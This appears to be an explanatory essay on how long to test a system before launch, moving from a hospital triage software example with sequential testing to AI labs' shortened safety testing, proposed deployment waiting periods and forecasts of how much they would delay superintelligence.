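Suppose the software misranks either 20 or 200 patients a year, and the network initially sees a 40% chance of the higher rate. At that rate, the software would add 200 misranked patients over the two years before anyone noticed. A test round of 3,000 cases has a 95% chance of exposing the problem.

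The reviewers' wages for one round come to $40,000, which equals the harm from misranking two patients if the network still values that harm at $20,000 per patient. The two and a half weeks of waiting take up nurses' time worth about $20,000, the equivalent of one more misranked patient. If the software is good, the nurses also misrank 3.8 patients during the wait whom the software would have ranked correctly.

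| Clean cases so far | Chance that the software is bad | Harm prevented by 3,000 more cases | Cost of 3,000 more cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 76 patients | 5.3 patients |
| 3,000 | 4.3% | 8.1 patients | 6.6 patients |
| 6,000 | 0.3% | 0.6 patients | 6.8 patients |

The first round is clearly worthwhile and the third clearly is not. The second is a close call because its advantage is narrow and the table leaves out false alarms. Good software has a 26% chance of failing at least once in each round, and when it does, reviewers need more cases to tell it from bad software. That extra work could cancel the second round's advantage.

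Under this rule, the network would stop after at most 6,000 cases, a fifth of the number its limit requires. The rule compares the software with the nurses, while the limit requires the software to be five times as good as they are. If the network insists on the limit, it accepts that nurses will misrank more patients in the meantime. It may still have good reason to insist, for example because the software would harm different patients from those it helps.

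The rule is also easy to abuse, because its result depends on the initial estimate of how likely the software is to be faulty. A manager who is 99% sure of the software would run no tests, since the first round would prevent an expected 1.9 misrankings but cost the equivalent of 6.8. Someone with no stake in the launch should therefore set the initial estimate, and the network should check whether a less favourable one would change the decision.

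The philosopher Nick Bostrom has studied the same trade-off for superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at almost every mental task. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* summarises his finding that a long delay is worthwhile only when safety improves at an intermediate rate. If it improves very fast, the risk soon falls anyway, and if it improves very slowly, waiting achieves little. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence will eventually be launched. He also weighs the risk against the deaths from ageing and disease that superintelligence might prevent, so someone who gives more weight to future generations would probably wait longer.

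### Getting more from each test

The network can save time by checking results as they arrive. If its plan requires 30,000 cases without a failure, testers can stop at the first failure, because the software can no longer pass. Software that fails on 1 patient in 1,000 will have its first failure after about 1,000 cases on average, so rejecting it takes about 167 hours of review, compared with 5,000 hours to approve software that passes.

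Testers still cannot approve the software as soon as the results look good, but sequential testing lets them stop early at points fixed in advance. The best-known version, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, keeps a running score. To tell a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 1,000, the score works like this:

1. Start at zero.
2. Add 2.3 for every failure, because a failure is ten times as likely with the bad software and the natural logarithm of 10 is 2.3.
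3. Subtract 0.0009 for every clean case, because a clean case is very slightly more likely with the good software.
4. Approve the software if the score falls to −2.94, reject it if the score reaches +2.94, and otherwise test another case.

These stopping points keep the chance of either mistake at about 5%. The software passes after 3,270 clean cases, and each failure adds about 2,560 to that number. Two failures within about the first 1,840 cases lead to rejection. Testing good software takes roughly 4,000 cases on average, compared with about 6,300 under a fixed plan with similar error rates.

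A pass shows only that the failure rate is probably closer to 1 in 10,000 than to 1 in 1,000. Software that fails on 1 patient in 3,000 could also pass. To show that the software meets the network's actual limit, testers would need to compare 1 in 100,000 with 1 in 10,000, which takes about 32,700 cases without a failure. Sequential testing therefore helps the network most when the software is bad or the standard is loose.

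It can also spend its tests where they matter most. For an estimate of total harm, statisticians recommend dividing the cases among groups of patients in proportion to:

share of patients × harm per failure × √(p × (1 − p))

Here p is a first guess at the group's failure rate, and the square root measures how uncertain each result is. Suppose 5% of patients have no blood pressure reading, and the software fails on 1 in 100 of them and 1 in 20,000 of the others. If failures are equally harmful in both groups, about 43% of the tests should go to the first group. If a failure in that group does twice as much harm, the share rises to 60%.

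The formula cannot assign tests to a group that nobody has thought of, and a wrong guess at p makes it assign tests to the wrong groups. So the network should keep some tests for a random sample of all patients.

### What a launch date does to a test

Suppose the network announces that the software will go live on 1 March. Before the announcement, the software was to stay off unless somebody showed that it met the limit, but now it will go live unless somebody shows that it is dangerous. When evidence is thin, the old standard keeps the software off and the new one lets it launch. If reviewers have time for only 1,000 cases, software that fails ten times as often as the limit allows has a 37% chance of producing no failures, which would leave anyone who objects to the launch with no failures to cite.

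A late project also tends to drop the slowest tests. Rehearsals with nurses take longer to arrange than automated tests, and testing whether nurses stop checking the ranks after a month takes at least a month, however many staff are assigned. These slow tests supply most of the evidence about the people around the software, but a report without them can still list thousands of passed cases.

Even a complete set of tests may finish too late to leave time for retesting. If reviewers find a serious failure a week before launch, engineers may repair it in time, but five reviewers would need another 25 weeks to check the repair on 30,000 fresh cases. The network must then launch with a known fault, launch with an untested repair or miss its date. People who promised the date have a strong reason to decide that the failure was minor.

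The network could avoid much of this by setting a date for the review and leaving the launch date open. It could also extend its contract for the old system by six months. That costs money, but the department would still have a working system if the network refused the software. Managers should usually expect at least one repair and leave time in the schedule for a second full test.

### Shortened testing at OpenAI

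The best-known evidence of this pressure at an AI company is a *Financial Times* report of April 2025, based on accounts from eight people familiar with the matter. According to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models, compared with six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who thought more powerful models needed more caution and called the change "reckless".

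The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes two more specific complaints. The first is that OpenAI had committed to testing whether further training could make a model more dangerous, for example on biological weapons, but had reportedly done so only for older, less capable models. This testing is slow and requires specially made data and outside experts. The second is that testers sometimes examined checkpoints, which are versions saved during training, while OpenAI was still changing the model. A former technical employee called that bad practice.

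OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the finished models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that no standard required the additional training, and said it followed best practices and documented them.

OpenAI has a point about efficiency, since the number of days does not measure how much testing took place. Testers can now use a program to run in an hour the questions that once took a team a month. But automation helps less with tests that need new data or scarce experts, which are the tests the sources said were missing. The report is therefore fairly strong evidence that testers had less time, and weaker evidence that OpenAI missed dangers as a result. To settle whether it did, OpenAI would have to publish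 which tests it dropped and what those tests had found in earlier models.

OpenAI was still working to short schedules in 2026. It released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after concluding that the model might be Critical, though some of the testing may have begun before it reached that conclusion.

METR and the other outsiders with employee-like access to Anthropic can prepare their tests while the company is still training a model. A short testing period before launch therefore limits them less, though they still need time with the finished version.

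### Minimum waiting periods

A deadline sets the latest day for a launch, and a minimum waiting period sets the earliest. If a company may not use a model before day 60, cutting its tests from 60 days to 10 won't let it use the model any sooner.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. The company aims to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. It may lengthen the wait later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

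Amodei recommends a longer wait, required by law, that would initially last 60 to 90 days and that a qualified agency could extend substantially. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes both passages in full. The 14-day commitment does not cover sales to customers, so it does not protect testing before a public release from launch deadlines. It also ends after a fixed time, whatever the tests have shown.

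*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes tying the wait more closely to testing. For each checkpoint, the developer would file a hash (a short fingerprint of its exact contents) with an auditor. The developer could then use the checkpoint only for safety testing for at least ten days, perhaps rising to 90. The hash would prevent the developer from testing one version and using another. In an emergency, the auditor could release a single named checkpoint early, for example to counter a model already causing damage.

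The developer could keep training during the wait. If the wait also blocked training, annawang argues, companies would have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. The wait should also lengthen over time, because some problems with more capable models take longer to appear, such as those that arise in large groups of agents or in models that remember earlier work.

*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a California bill of December 2026 that combines a waiting period with a cap on the share of computing power a company may spend on frontier research. During the wait, a developer could train the model, test it, sell access to it or use it for safety and security, but could not use it to automate frontier research. The wait would restart whenever the developer changed the model. This would stop a company from using an altered version early, but fixing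 even a small fault on the last day would also restart the wait. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors.

### How much time the waits would buy

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how long such waits would delay superintelligence, using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group that favours slower development. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the project's own estimates for two earlier milestones.

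| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

Every new generation of models has to wait, so the total delay to superintelligence is longer than a single wait. But each wait delays research by much less than its full length, because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose a new model makes research 25% faster than the old one. In a 60-day wait, researchers using the old model achieve what would take 48 days with the new one, so the wait delays them by 12 days.

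Häggström's estimate leaves this out. He multiplies 14 days by six generations of models and gets 84 days, assuming no progress happens during the waits. He intends that assumption to be generous to Anthropic, but still considers the result hopelessly small.

In his forecasts, Lifland assumes that the 60-to-90-day wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which he calls generous. He also assumes that companies keep to the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress. His figures are medians of very wide ranges. They come from the same forecasting model that Gould and Bostock used, so his agreement with them is not independent confirmation.

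ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, shows how much one assumption can matter. The AI Futures Project assumes that AI's judgement about research improves quickly. ronbodkin built a similar model in which AI is slower to learn whether a gain on a test has any real value. This moved the date at which AI can do nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029. That is a difference of 20 months, several times the delay expected from a 60-day wait. Both versions also assume that computing power grows by about 180% a year, however fast AI advances.

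How much a delay slows research also depends on how much AI now contributes to that research. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, because the company would have had good reason to buy more computing power for experiments at the same time. He borrows a formula in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45, so doubling labour alone, by adding AI researchers, speeds up progress by only 46%. If he is right, holding back a new model would slow research less than METR's figure suggests, and a limit on computing power would be more effective.

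Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that such a limit could provide much more time. They would let companies spend at most 15% of their computing power on making AI more capable, starting in January 2027, and expect this to delay the period of fastest progress by a year. The limit could be combined with a wait before deployment. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) expect a limit to slow research immediately and a wait to have more of its effect later, because a wait of fixed length holds back a larger advance as progress speeds up.

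By these estimates, Anthropic's 14 days are a small measure, though probably a larger one than the six-week delay to its next training run. Lifland expects that delay to push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues, and thinks this estimate is slightly low. Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his waiting periods, as proposed, would not provide that much time.

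### Competitors, idle time and unequal burdens

American developers are so closely matched that one adopting a 60-day wait on its own might lose its lead. The Straits Times presents the gap between Anthropic's 14 days and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends as a sign of pressure from investors and competition.

Häggström rejects this excuse, arguing that a company on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay, whatever its competitors do. That follows if one company's restraint makes the disaster later or less likely, but it is less clear if a careless competitor takes the lead and causes it at about the same time.

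Amodei expects a leading company to influence the others by example. He says he asked new employees to tell the companies they had turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies often became more interested in the practice. But he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. A shared rule would address the problem more directly, since no company would fall behind by obeying it.

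Companies would need to be able to check that the others were obeying. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) points out that a company could break almost any such rule by doing the forbidden research on unmonitored computers. Even a rule about waiting would therefore need audited records of how companies use their computing power.

A U.S. law would not bind China. If China did not slow down too, a 126-day delay would use up about 70% of a 6-month American lead, or about a third of a 12-month lead. Supporters of a delay have several replies.

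- China might slow down as well. Chinese companies can train their models on the answers of American ones or steal American methods, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slower American progress would leave them less to copy.
- The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, according to Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*. As AI does more of the research, that advantage increasingly turns into faster progress. Parrack acknowledges that the argument could fail, for instance if export controls stopped working.
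- Amodei thinks that the country has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, though he criticises much else in the essay.

These replies are plausible for a delay of a few months, but not for the many years that Lifland thinks are necessary to make the risk very small. He accepts that a slowdown that long probably requires an agreement with China.

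In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that Anthropic's chief executive should set the pace for everyone, because Anthropic is winning the race. This is a good reason not to let a company decide how long the wait before deployment should be, but a weaker reason to oppose a wait that a legislature sets and an agency enforces.

A company could also leave a model untouched for 14 days and know no more about it at the end. There is some evidence that Anthropic used the delay to its training run, since it moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is not clear from that number how serious the issues were or how many the staff would have fixed anyway.

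*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) also suggests that how a company uses its resources matters more than the delay. In this economic model, a developer moves computing power from serving customers to safety research, most of it early, without slowing its other research. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the chance at full speed is lower to begin with. Of the plans tested, those that also slowed research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point. The starting probabilities are assumptions, as is the rate at which extra research makes AI safer, which nobody has measured.

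Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes that no company be allowed to use a model to build its successor until the public has been able to use it for at least 90 days. Users would find faults that the company's staff had missed, and governments would see how capable the models had become. Companies could take time to build safeguards before releasing a model. Patel argues that a model too dangerous for the public is certainly too dangerous to use for building the next one.

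A company should not trust a model with its own research merely because no outsider can misuse it there. But a public release requires defences against millions of strangers, some of whom want to build a weapon, while internal use involves staff the company can vet and monitor. A model could therefore be too dangerous to release but fairly safe for a narrow internal task. Ninety days of public chats might also reveal little about how thousands of agents would behave while training a new model.

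A wait would burden some developers more than others. Anthropic's version applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a company in second place could copy the leader's last model and never have to wait. A small developer might have no earlier model good enough to work with in the meantime. The California bill exempts small developers by covering only those that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained at least one very large model. The bill would burden a company that improves its model every week much more than one that releases one big model a year, because each change restarts the wait.
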